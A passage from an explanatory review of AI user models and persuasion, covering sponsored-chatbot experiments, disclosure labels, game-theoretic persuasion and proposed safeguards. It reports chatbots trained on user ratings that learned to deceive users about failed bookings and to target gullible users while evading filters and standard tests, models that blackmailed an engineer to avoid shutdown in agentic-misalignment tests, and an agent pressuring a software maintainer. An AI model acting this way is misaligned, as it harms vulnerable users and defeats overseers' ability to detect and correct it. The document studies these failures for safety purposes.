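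At the end of the study, the researchers tested whether people would accept the chatbot's suggestions for unusual uses of a household item. Personalisation didn't lead people to accept more impossible suggestions. People whose chatbot had memory accepted more of the plausible ones (p = 0.027), but this was an exploratory result among many comparisons. The chatbot was also trying to give good advice, so the study can't show how much the same history would help a chatbot that was trying to sell something.

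These experiments also did not let the model learn over a long period which tactics work on a particular person. *MERIT* (2026) describes an agent designed to do this. Over several years of simulated conversations with the same person, it records their current trust and receptiveness, which strategies have succeeded with them, and how they make concessions. Such a record is much closer to what Rosenberg feared than a list of demographic details is.

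The experiments also do not test some of the most valuable uses of a user model. Researchers choose the issue or product in advance, and participants have already agreed to take part in the conversation. An operator can choose whom to approach, when, and with which offer. Salvi and colleagues picked their sponsored books at random, and they note that an advertiser who matched books to readers might have done better. A user model could therefore be very useful to an operator even if it hardly improves the wording of an argument.

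There is good evidence that adding a short user profile makes little difference to how persuasive a language model's political arguments are in long text conversations. The evidence about purchases, long histories and repeated contact is too weak to support a conclusion.

### An experiment that would decide

To test whether the effects are small because the user models contain too little information, researchers could recruit people willing to share several months of their chatbot conversations and purchases. Everyone would talk to the same model, with the best general instructions available, and the researchers would choose its persuasive goal before giving it any history. For each participant, they would randomly choose whether to give the model that person's own history, someone else's history, or none. Whenever the model received a history, it would also get the same instructions to personalise.

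The group with someone else's history is needed because instructions to personalise can change the result by themselves, as they seem to have done in two of the studies above. A group with no history is also needed, because tailoring to the wrong person can make messages less persuasive. If people's own histories worked better than other people's but no better than none, having the right history would not have made the model more persuasive.

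Within each group, half of the participants would have an ordinary conversation with the model. For the other half, the model would write all of its messages in advance, so that it couldn't adapt to replies. These messages would match the ordinary conversations in length and number of claims. Comparing the two halves would separate how much stored data helps from how much adapting to replies helps. The researchers would measure political opinions and real purchases, then follow up several months later.

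The groups would have to be large. Suppose the final ratings of people who start with the same opinion have a standard deviation of 15 points. Researchers would then need about 3,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point gain, and about 400 to have the same chance of detecting a 3-point gain. The GPT-4 debates had 150 people per group.

If giving a model people's own histories added less than a point over giving it no history, for both purchases and opinions, the reply that user models have been too thin would fail. A gain of several points would mean that the 0.43-point gain found so far reflects how little information the models had about people, and that assistants with long memories are more persuasive than today's experiments suggest.

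## How training can produce steering that nobody designed

In the persuasion experiments, researchers decided what the language model should argue for. A deployed assistant can get aims other than the user's from three sources. The operator can write them into the assistant's instructions. Training can reward a proxy for helpfulness, such as a thumbs-up, that the assistant can earn without helping anyone. The model can also develop goals during training that neither the operator nor the reward specified.

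A travel assistant might try to talk someone out of booking a flight for different reasons. The operator may have instructed it to sell train tickets. Users may have given low ratings whenever a booking failed, so that training favoured replies that avoided bookings. Or the model may have picked up an objection to air travel from the text it learned from. An auditor could find the sales aim in the instructions and look for the effect of the ratings in the training data, but an objection picked up in training leaves no written record.

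### Advertising in assistants

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT at the start of 2026, according to KESQ's *Ads have arrived in ChatGPT* (2026). Salvi and colleagues note that companies had earlier called chat advertising "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT was reaching 1.2 billion people a week by October, and introduces a visual ad format and more tools for measuring an ad's effect.

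ChatGPT's ads appear on the Free and Go plans. According to *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026), the system picks them by the topic of the current conversation and doesn't use past chats or memories. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that interprets what the user wants over several turns, runs auctions and serves the ads.

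Even without memories, a user model can include someone's goal, budget and worries, because a single conversation can reveal them. Some of the topics are also sensitive. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that by August 2026, OpenAI allowed some health and finance ads and had changed its rules four times since March. Someone who asks about a debt or a symptom may be easier to sell to because they are anxious.

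An ad placed near an answer doesn't have to change the answer. But in September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let people who click on an ad talk to an agent that a business sponsors. This kind of agent could do the job of PRACMA's car seller with a much better command of language.

The book-buying experiment by Salvi and colleagues gives some idea of how well this could work. Besides the two chatbots described earlier, it included an ordinary search page and two more versions of the persuasive chatbot, one with a warning and "Sponsored" labels and one with instructions to hide its intent. The detection score is the share of the books each person named as promoted that really were sponsored, averaged across people. Those who noticed no bias score zero.

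| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

A fifth of the books were sponsored, so random choices would have given a rate of 20%. The warning and labels lowered the persuasive chatbot's rate by only 5.7 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Most people who saw them still chose a sponsored book, although Kobsa had hoped that people who knew a computer represented a company would be on their guard. Hiding the chatbot's intent made it less persuasive, but its users still chose sponsored books at nearly twice the rate of people using the search page, and only 14.6% of the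 chatbot's users reported any bias.

Afterwards, the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again between their book and a dollar. In the three persuasion groups, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 points. Only 30% to 39% of each group in the experiment had kept it at first, so roughly one in seven of those people changed their minds. The rest may have liked the book or not minded how they came to choose it.

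All five language models in the experiment followed the instruction to persuade, with no significant differences between them. Models also respond to gentler instructions. When Wu and colleagues nudged 23 models toward a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, most of the models recommended it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiment on 12 models with similar results, then looked for ways a user could get around the nudge. The most effective was a request of about thirty tokens, which cut sponsored recommendations to a forty-seventh of their previous rate in ten open models and to zero in two of OpenAI's. But only people who suspect a problem will think to make such a request.

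This is strong evidence that an assistant can steer real people's purchases when its operator tells it to, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI or any other company gives its assistant such instructions.

### How a reward makes steering pay

Training on a proxy reward can produce steering even if nobody wants it. If the reward depends on the user's later reaction, a reply can raise it by giving users something they value or by changing what they believe, feel or want so that they react better. Training reinforces both. Users who approve because the model has steered them make the steering look correct, just as the Excel users seemed to confirm wrong advice by following it.

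Whether steering gets more approval than honest help depends on which users the model steers. Suppose that 60% of users approve of honest help, and that a tenth of users are susceptible to steering. When steered, 90% of the susceptible users approve, but only 30% of the others do, because they find it irritating.

| What the model does | Approval among the susceptible 10% | Approval among the other 90% | Overall approval |
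|---|---|---|---|
| Helps everyone honestly | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Steers everyone | 90% | 30% | 36% |
| Steers only the susceptible | 90% | 60% | 63% |

A user model lets an AI model gain approval by steering, because the AI can identify the susceptible users and steer them. If it couldn't tell users apart, it would lose approval by steering, so training would discourage it.

No real model would identify them perfectly. Let d be the detection rate, the share of susceptible users that the model steers, and f the false-alarm rate, the share of other users that it steers by mistake. Each correct detection adds 30 points of approval and each false alarm costs 30, so

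Overall approval = 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.3 × d − 0.9 × 0.3 × f

This exceeds 60% only if the detection rate d is more than nine times the false-alarm rate f, because there are nine times as many people to misjudge as to detect. With a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, approval rises to about 61%. If the false-alarm rate is 10% instead, approval falls to 59.7%, and the model would get more approval by helping everyone honestly.

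For an individual user, the rule is to steer when they are more than 50% likely to be susceptible. This is the same threshold calculation that LookOut uses, except with approval instead of the user's utility, but training can produce the rule without anyone stating it.

The company would see approval rise from 60% to 63%, which would look like an improvement in the product. If it read a random sample of conversations, it would find honest help in nine out of ten.

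### Changing people's tastes

The example assumes that some users are susceptible, others aren't, and neither group changes. A system that deals with the same people for months could also make them easier to please. Researchers studied this possibility in recommender systems before chatbots became common.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) describes a simulation in which a standard learning algorithm recommended media to simulated users and learned to shift their preferences through its recommendations. The researchers had designed the simulated users to change in a way they believed social media users do, so the result shows that an ordinary algorithm can find and exploit such an effect, but not how large the effect is in real people.

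*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) gives the example of a shop whose recommender learns to shift customers' preferences to maximise sales, at the customers' expense, although nobody at the shop intended it. The paper argues that such policies are "bound to arise" as platforms try to increase engagement over long periods, but small simulations can't support a claim that strong. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes measuring preference shifts before releasing a recommender and penalising the unwanted ones.

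### Chatbots that learn whom to manipulate

Chatbot companies can collect user feedback at little cost, and at least one large company has used feedback from its chatbot for training. Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a "Love" reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a reward model to predict these reactions from the reply and up to ten turns of conversation, and combining its score with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. Because the predicted reaction depends on the conversation, such a reward can favour different replies for different people.

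*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what a chatbot learns when its only reward is users' ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot toward the best-rated sixteenth of its conversations and away from the worst-rated sixteenth.

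They set up four kinds of conversation, in which the simulated users tended to reward the wrong thing:

- Some users wanted encouragement for a harmful habit, such as drinking or gambling.
- Some wanted to book a ticket or a table, but the booking tool always failed and they couldn't see the error.
- Some were undecided about doing something harmful for the first time.
- Some asked political questions that revealed their own views.

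Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged the habits, left out the drawbacks of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political views. It told people that failed bookings had gone through. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem proposed taking medication from work to sell, and the chatbot called this a temporary loan.

In these first experiments, every user rewarded the harmful replies. The researchers then made most users in the therapy-style conversations give sensible ratings. The chatbot could read notes about each user, and these described the susceptible ones as gullible or dependent on it and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while treating everyone else properly. With the approval rates in the earlier example, a group this small would be worth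 steering only if the detection rate were more than 49 times the false-alarm rate, and the notes made such accuracy possible.

In follow-up experiments, half of the users were susceptible, and the researchers varied the clues to which ones. In one version, the notes differed only in saying that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the susceptible users faster than when the notes described them as gullible. It therefore didn't need to represent gullibility itself, since any visible trait that predicted approval was enough.

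In another version, both groups started with identical notes and messages, so the chatbot had to infer the user's type from the conversation. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others, a ratio of 3.75. With the earlier approval rates, this behavior would earn the chatbot more approval overall if half of users were susceptible, but not if only a tenth were. Williams and colleagues expect both rates of harmful replies to change with the share of susceptible users.

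The researchers had trouble preventing or detecting the behaviour. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. A filter that removed harmful conversations from training worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, however, the chatbot stopped lying about the failed booking and learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The filter often missed this. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language found no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users. Such tests are unlikely to include the clues that set off the behaviour.

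When the researchers had a model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good, so an auditor who searched the reasoning for hostile intentions would have found very little.

Much of the set-up was artificial. Booking tools always failed, harmful choices reliably turned out to be pleasant, and the users were language models instructed to reward bad advice. The study is good evidence that training on ratings can teach a model to find and exploit a vulnerable minority of users if those users reward it for doing so. It can't show how many real people would. Williams and colleagues reply that even a very small number would be enough for a model to learn this behavior.

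In experiments with real people by Wen and colleagues, training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who judged their answers. A model usually has no information about the paid evaluator who will rate it, so it can learn only tricks that work on evaluators in general, whereas a chatbot that learns from its own users can tailor its tricks to each person.

Competition for an audience can have similar effects. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences. Sales rose by 6.3%, while deceptive marketing increased by 14.0%.

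### Sycophancy and memory

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A proxy reward appears to have caused this behaviour. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

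This case involved real users of a real product, so it gives better evidence than a simulation does that a proxy reward can go wrong in practice. The cause is less certain, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. There is also no sign that GPT-4o singled out susceptible people, as the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues did. OpenAI had seen user memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

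*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested how memory affects sycophancy with 38 students, who used a chatbot for two weeks and sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then put ten requests for personal advice to five language models, based on Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

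Each model answered under three conditions: with no context, with a student's full conversation history, and with a memory profile that summarised that history. The changes in the table are regression estimates in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
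| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

Sycophancy rose sharply with memory profiles, but the information in the profiles may not be the cause. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and the full histories did not. In two of the models the researchers checked, sycophancy was no higher when the model's estimate of the student's personality was more accurate. Even unrelated conversations with nothing about the student raised the sycophancy rate by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout. Much of the extra agreement therefore seems to come from a long context or the instruction to personalise.

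The models' knowledge of the user did matter when they explained political issues. Students rated how accurately Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini had inferred their politics, on a five-point scale, and how closely each explanation matched their own views, on a four-point scale. For each extra point of accuracy, the match rating was 0.20 points higher on average for Claude and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini. Simply adding the conversation history had no significant effect.

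A closer match can help the reader, as when a tutor explains an unfamiliar policy by starting from the reader's own concerns. But if a model leaves out the best objections to get higher ratings from readers, it is steering them. The students' scores can't distinguish between these cases.

*PersistBench* (2026) pairs questions whose answers shouldn't depend on the user's opinion with stored memories that contain false or extreme views. It tests for three failures: repeating the user's belief, flattering an identity that matters to them, and deferring to expertise they claim to have. For example, if a user once mentioned being an expert in something, the model might confirm their mistakes for months without the user knowing that the remark was still in memory.

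### Goals the model acquired in training

In 2025, Anthropic published tests that put AI models from several companies into fictional dilemmas. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) recounts how some of the models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic calls this kind of behaviour agentic misalignment, which means that a model acting on its own pursues an aim against the wishes of the people it works for.

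Blackmail needs a user model because the blackmailer has to know what someone wants to keep private and predict that they will give in to prevent its exposure. A blackmailer can choose a threat using the same kind of prediction that PRACMA made about car buyers.

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude 4 did this mainly because of a gap in its safety training, rather than because some part of its training had rewarded such behaviour. The safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats, but in the tests the model acted through software tools. The researchers think that in this unfamiliar setting Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in fiction often do.

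Two findings support this explanation. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In one experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The apparent goal may therefore have been closer to a role. That distinction wouldn't help a person being threatened, but a role, unlike a lasting goal, may disappear when the situation changes.

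The operator's instructions can also contribute. Kutasov and colleagues describe scenarios, structured like the tests, that give the assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The assistant may then avoid shutdown in order to finish the job. Such a test shows that a model will harm someone to reach a goal, but not that training gave the model that goal.

*AM-Bench* (2026) ran ten models through 35 scenarios of this kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved in an average of 62.1% of runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never did. When the scenario included neither a threat to the model nor an opportunity to act on it, misbehavior rates were close to zero. So the high averages in these tests come from situations that researchers built to provoke misbehavior.

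Anthropic says its models stopped blackmailing people in these tests starting with Claude Haiku 4.5, The Jerusalem Post reported in May 2026. But a perfect score can be misleading. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the tests, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. In situations very different from that training, however, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

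System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, also cover manipulation. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tested how well a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests, could run a simulated influence campaign. This version scored in the range that Anthropic associates with the second tier of its scale for harmful manipulation. Anthropic cautions that the test uses simulated targets and appears to have become too easy to measure further progress.

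The Mythos result concerns what a model can do when asked. Akbulut and colleagues measure this separately from how often a model uses manipulative tactics, which they call its propensity. A model could be very good at running an influence campaign yet never manipulate the people it talks to. The result is therefore more relevant to what an operator could do with such a model than to whether the model has manipulative goals.

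In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in more recent models. In some simulations, models coached people to disclose confidential information. The researchers were searching for failures and adjusted the scenarios to the models, so the results don't show how common such behaviour is in ordinary use. Some models also wrote that they might be in a test, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in 12 of 20 runs of one scenario.

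Lynch and colleagues also describe an incident outside the laboratory. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected a change that an autonomous AI agent had submitted. The agent then published an attack that used information about him to pressure him into reversing the decision. But the agent may only have been pursuing a task its owner had set, so the incident is weak evidence of a goal acquired in training.

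## What can keep a user model working for the user

Kobsa ended the 1993 survey with eight guidelines for researchers and developers, meant to prevent the misuse of user models:

- Tell users that the system models them, so that they can decide whether to consent.
- Tell them that the system may be wrong about them.
- Tell them that it may serve someone else's interests, such as a company's.
- Let them inspect their user model and, if necessary, change it.
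- Let them switch it off, if that is technically possible.
- Be cautious about modelling long-term characteristics, which are more personal and probably more harmful if misused.
- Don't use the recognition of goals and plans to screen people's reasons for using a system.
- Make the results of user-modelling research available to the public.

Kobsa doubted whether two of these would work. He expected many user models to contain an enormous number of trivial assumptions that are hard to translate into ordinary English, so people might not understand the models they inspected. He also thought an off switch might be impossible in many applications, because a system may need a user model to hold a coherent conversation.

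Language models have weakened the first doubt and strengthened the second. A general user model already consists of English sentences, and the TalkTuner dashboard let people read and change four of a chatbot's hidden estimates about them. But turning off a chatbot's memory doesn't stop it from inferring things about the user from the current conversation.

The first three guidelines rely on people to protect themselves once they know what the system is doing. Economists have worked out how much this knowledge helps someone who reasons perfectly.

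### Persuading someone who knows what you want

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants only to reach the right verdict. Both believe that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call, and must then report the full result. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and why.

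The judge acquits everyone if there is no evidence and convicts only the guilty 30% if the evidence is complete. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that incriminates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 guilty people and 30 innocent ones, so an incriminated defendant is 50% likely to be guilty. That is just enough for a conviction under the model's assumption that an undecided judge does what the prosecutor prefers. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty.

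The judge is no worse off for this. The verdict is right for the 30 guilty defendants and the 40 innocent ones whom the investigation clears, 70 in all, and acquitting everyone would also have been right 70 times. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (2020) likewise notes that in this kind of persuasion the listener does exactly as well as with no information. It then studies listeners who find listening a burden and can walk away. A persuader may have to offer them more to keep them listening. Being free to leave therefore protects users, and companion apps weaken that protection when they delay a goodbye.

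Harm becomes possible when the listener reasons badly. In *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, de Clippel and Zhang (2022) extended the analysis to listeners who make mistakes with probabilities, and asked when persuasion leaves them worse off. The prosecutor example can show how this happens. Evidence that is r times as likely if the defendant is guilty should multiply the odds of guilt by r. Suppose a credulous judge multiplies them by r² instead, as if all the evidence had come in twice, and a sceptical judge multiplies them by only √r. The prosecutor designs the best investigation for each:

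| Judge | Defendants convicted | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three, with no evidence | 0% | 70% |
| Correct reasoner | 60% | 70% |
| Credulous | 76% | 54% |
| Sceptical | 43% | 87% |

The credulous judge would have done better to ignore the prosecutor. The sceptical judge does best, because the prosecutor must supply strong evidence to get any convictions.

The prosecutor has to know which judges are credulous in order to exploit them. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) explicitly assumes that the sender (here, the prosecutor) knows the receiver's rule for updating beliefs. If half of all judges are credulous and the rest reason correctly, a prosecutor who can't tell them apart does best with the original investigation, and both kinds of judge are right 70% of the time. A prosecutor with a user model that identifies the credulous judges gives them weaker evidence,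 and their accuracy falls to 54% while the others stay at 70%. NAG's user model contained this sort of information in its multipliers for overconfidence and neglected base rates.

These figures also depend on the prosecutor's commitment to report whatever the investigation finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow give examples of rules that enforce such a commitment: American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused, and researchers must register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone if they want a major medical journal to consider it. A shopping assistant usually has no comparable obligation. Its users don't know how it chooses which facts to mention, and the company can change the method at any time, so even a perfect reasoner couldn't repeat the judge's calculation.

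Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied advice without such a commitment. Their adviser knows something the listener doesn't, can say anything about it, and wants a somewhat different outcome from the listener. In equilibrium, the adviser in effect reports only a range that contains the truth. Under some further assumptions, the advice becomes more informative as their interests get closer.

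Suppose the right amount for a user to spend on a laptop is equally likely to be anything up to $1,000. The assistant knows the amount but is designed to get the user to spend $100 more, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its target. If the user believed exact figures, the assistant would overstate the amount by $100. A user who knew this would subtract $100, so the assistant would add $200, and so on until the user could learn nothing from an exact figure.

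The assistant can still credibly say whether the amount is above or below $300. The user then spends the middle of the reported range, which is $650 or $150. If the right amount is exactly $300, the assistant's target is $400, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by misreporting the range. An assistant that aimed for only $50 extra could credibly distinguish three ranges, while one that aimed for $250 extra or more couldn't say anything credible.

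Knowing about a bias can therefore leave the user worse off. A trusting user overspends by $100 every time, but the wary user's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about $176, because the ranges are so vague. The wary user does better only if the bias is above about $290, and with a bias that large, the wary user ignores the advice altogether.

Real people follow these theories only roughly. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) tested them in an experiment, and people reacted to commitment in the direction the theory predicts. But some senders revealed more than predicted when the information was verifiable and less when it wasn't. Facts that users can check may therefore protect them more in practice than the theory implies.

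### Labels and warnings

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Telling people this seems to do almost nothing to reduce persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. The message's persuasiveness didn't differ significantly between the groups.

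Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared a label of this kind with a statement of what the chatbot was trying to do. They had 1,500 British adults each talk with an OpenAI model about one of 60 policies, chosen because earlier AI conversations had changed people's opinions on them by a relatively large amount. They instructed the chatbot to argue for the policy using facts and evidence and not to reveal this goal. The chatbot had no information about which notice each person had seen, so it behaved the same way for everyone.

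| What people saw | Average shift toward the policy (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| A card and a banner identifying the chatbot as AI | 13.1 |
| The same, with the chatbot's instructions added to the card | 6.3 |

At least 98% of every group, including those who saw no label, said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI, so the label gave people no new information. The fuller card quoted the position the chatbot would argue for, its method and its instruction to hide the goal. People who saw this card argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, though they weren't significantly angrier.

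This is good evidence that a statement of purpose can work, at least the first time someone sees one. People may stop noticing it if it appears every day. Everyone had to exchange at least two rounds of messages, so we can't tell from the experiment how many people would have closed the window after reading the card. The admission that the chatbot was supposed to hide its goal may also have caused much of the effect, and few companies would choose to print that.

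The book-buying experiment by Salvi and colleagues is less encouraging. A warning and "Sponsored" labels didn't significantly reduce how often shoppers chose sponsored books, though the standard errors are large enough to allow a true drop of about 12 points. Shoppers may have learned too little from the labels, which showed which books the chatbot was promoting but not that it might describe the other books less warmly. Shoppers also had less reason to resist, because someone who picks a sponsored novel that sounds good may not lose anything.

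Without labels, only 22% of the persuasive chatbot's users reported any bias, but about 80% of the books those users named as promoted were sponsored. A warning that explained how the chatbot was slanting its descriptions might have helped the other users more than a label did, though Salvi and colleagues didn't test one.

Companies have a reason not to disclose a chatbot's instructions, since participants who saw them found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A company could also publish a misleading statement of purpose, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that any statement of purpose should be binding and open to audit.

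Even an honest company can disclose only the aims it knows about. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' ratings learned to encourage gullible people's bad habits without being instructed to, so quoting its instructions would not have revealed this.

### Changing what counts as success

When steering comes from training, a designer can try to change what the training rewards. In the earlier LookOut example, some people made an appointment only because the calendar had opened, and these appointments were logged as successes. If the program counted a success only when the person had the goal anyway, its success rate would fall from 53% to 30%, below the users' threshold, and it would learn to wait.

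Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a general version of this. The designer draws a causal graph of how the system's actions lead to reward and marks the parts that the system shouldn't use as a means to an end. Farquhar and colleagues call these parts the delicate state, and a user's preferences are one of their main examples. The designer then forecasts how the delicate state Z would develop if the system followed some default behaviour, and scores each action a as if Z had developed that way:

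Score(a) = expected reward from a, with Z held to its default course

In the simplest example, a program earns 10 points for reaching an ice cream by a short path and 1 point for taking a long path, because the ice cream melts on the way. A person beside a river is blocking the short path. A program trained in the ordinary way pushes the person into the river. If the score assumes that the person stays on the path whatever the program does, pushing earns nothing, so the program takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the next forecast starts with the person in the river, and the program takes the short path.

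This depends on forecasting what the user would do without the system's action. For a single action, an experiment can provide the forecast. LookOut could leave the calendar closed for a random tenth of messages and count how often users opened it themselves. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments alone can't identify these effects over several steps. To forecast how someone's views would have developed over months without a chatbot, a company would have to rely on assumptions.

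The method also removes only the incentive to change people, so people may still change. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in a simulation where users become more interested in whatever articles they see. Their objective slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' preferences, without much loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is safe only if side effects on the delicate state are unlikely to be bad, and Farquhar and colleagues say proving this is an open problem.

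*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* proposes penalising recommenders for shifting users' preferences. Before a company releases a new recommender, a model trained on past interactions predicts how it would change people's preferences. The recommender then has to choose items that score well by three sets of preferences: the user's current ones, the ones they started with, and the ones they would have developed if they had seen random recommendations. If a recommender gets someone hooked on angry political videos, those videos may score well only by the person's current preferences.

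The table shows the results for simulated users:

| Recommender trained for long-term engagement | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| With the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced engagement by about 30%, but the simulated users got items that suited the preferences they would have had without the recommender's influence. A company that earns money from engagement would have to accept that loss. The researchers had also set up the simulation so that a recommender would gain by shifting preferences, and real users' preferences depend on much more than the recommendations they see.

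The penalty can also apply to welcome changes, such as a growing taste for jazz. Calculating it requires a detailed model of how recommendations change people. A company could use the same model to train a recommender to shift preferences on purpose, much as Dezfouli and colleagues trained their adversary against a model of human choices.

Neither method would reliably stop a chatbot from exploiting traits people already have. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot didn't need to change gullible users' preferences to get them to approve of bad advice. A designer could add users' beliefs to the delicate state, but honest advice also earns approval by changing what people believe. A tutor trained this way, for example, would get no reward for the effects of what its students learned.

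### Limiting what the model contains

In *The Ghost in the Machine*, Kuss and Leenes (2020) argue that the amount of data a conversational agent processes directly affects its potential to manipulate. Regulating that data therefore indirectly regulates manipulation. The paper concludes that the EU's data protection and privacy law gives some protection but doesn't yet address the main problems.

Later experiments only partly support the link between data and manipulation. Personal data added little to political persuasion, and the chatbot that sold books had no stored profile of its users. A ban on stored profiles would have reduced persuasion very little in either case. It would do more to restrain an operator who uses the data to choose whom to approach and when, as notification systems do.

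Kobsa's advice about long-term characteristics applies here. An assistant needs to detect that someone is in a hurry today if it is to keep its answers short, but it seldom needs a permanent record that they are lonely or bad with money. An operator could use that record for years to find people who are easy to sell to.

Users could also hold the model themselves. Kobsa's survey describes UM, a toolkit Kay was developing in 1990, which stored the user model in text files that belonged to the user. Each entry came with lists of evidence for and against it. Users could change anything in the model, and Kay accepted that some might sabotage their own. A false entry in a helpful program's model mostly hurts the user who made it, but one in a seller's model can protect the user, much as the car buyer protected himself by delaying his question about air conditioning.

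A program on the user's own computer could tell a shop only that the user wants a laptop for video editing, and keep their income private. It could also screen the shop's messages using the user's utilities, as Bayesphone did with calls. But the shop's chatbot could still infer a lot from whatever the user typed, and could slant its descriptions.

### Keeping the sponsor out of the answer

The book-buying experiment offers a direct test of separating advertising from advice. Salvi and colleagues randomly assigned people to a chatbot told to persuade or to one with the same interface that only listed sponsored books first. Leaving out the instruction to persuade lowered the share who chose a sponsored book by 34 percentage points, about six times the drop with the labels and warning.

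Placement alone still had some effect. People chose sponsored books somewhat more often than they would have by chance, and after they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by 3.2 percentage points. But people can scroll past a sponsored item at the top of a list or learn to distrust that position, which they can't do with a sales pitch that runs through the whole answer.

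Putting advertisements in a separate box doesn't guarantee this separation. If a company trains the answering model to increase advertising revenue, the model may learn to steer people toward the advertisements without being instructed to. Someone checking for this would need to see how the company trained the model as well as the model's instructions. Salvi and colleagues note that auditing such systems is hard without access to their objectives, constraints and logs.

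### Bans and tests

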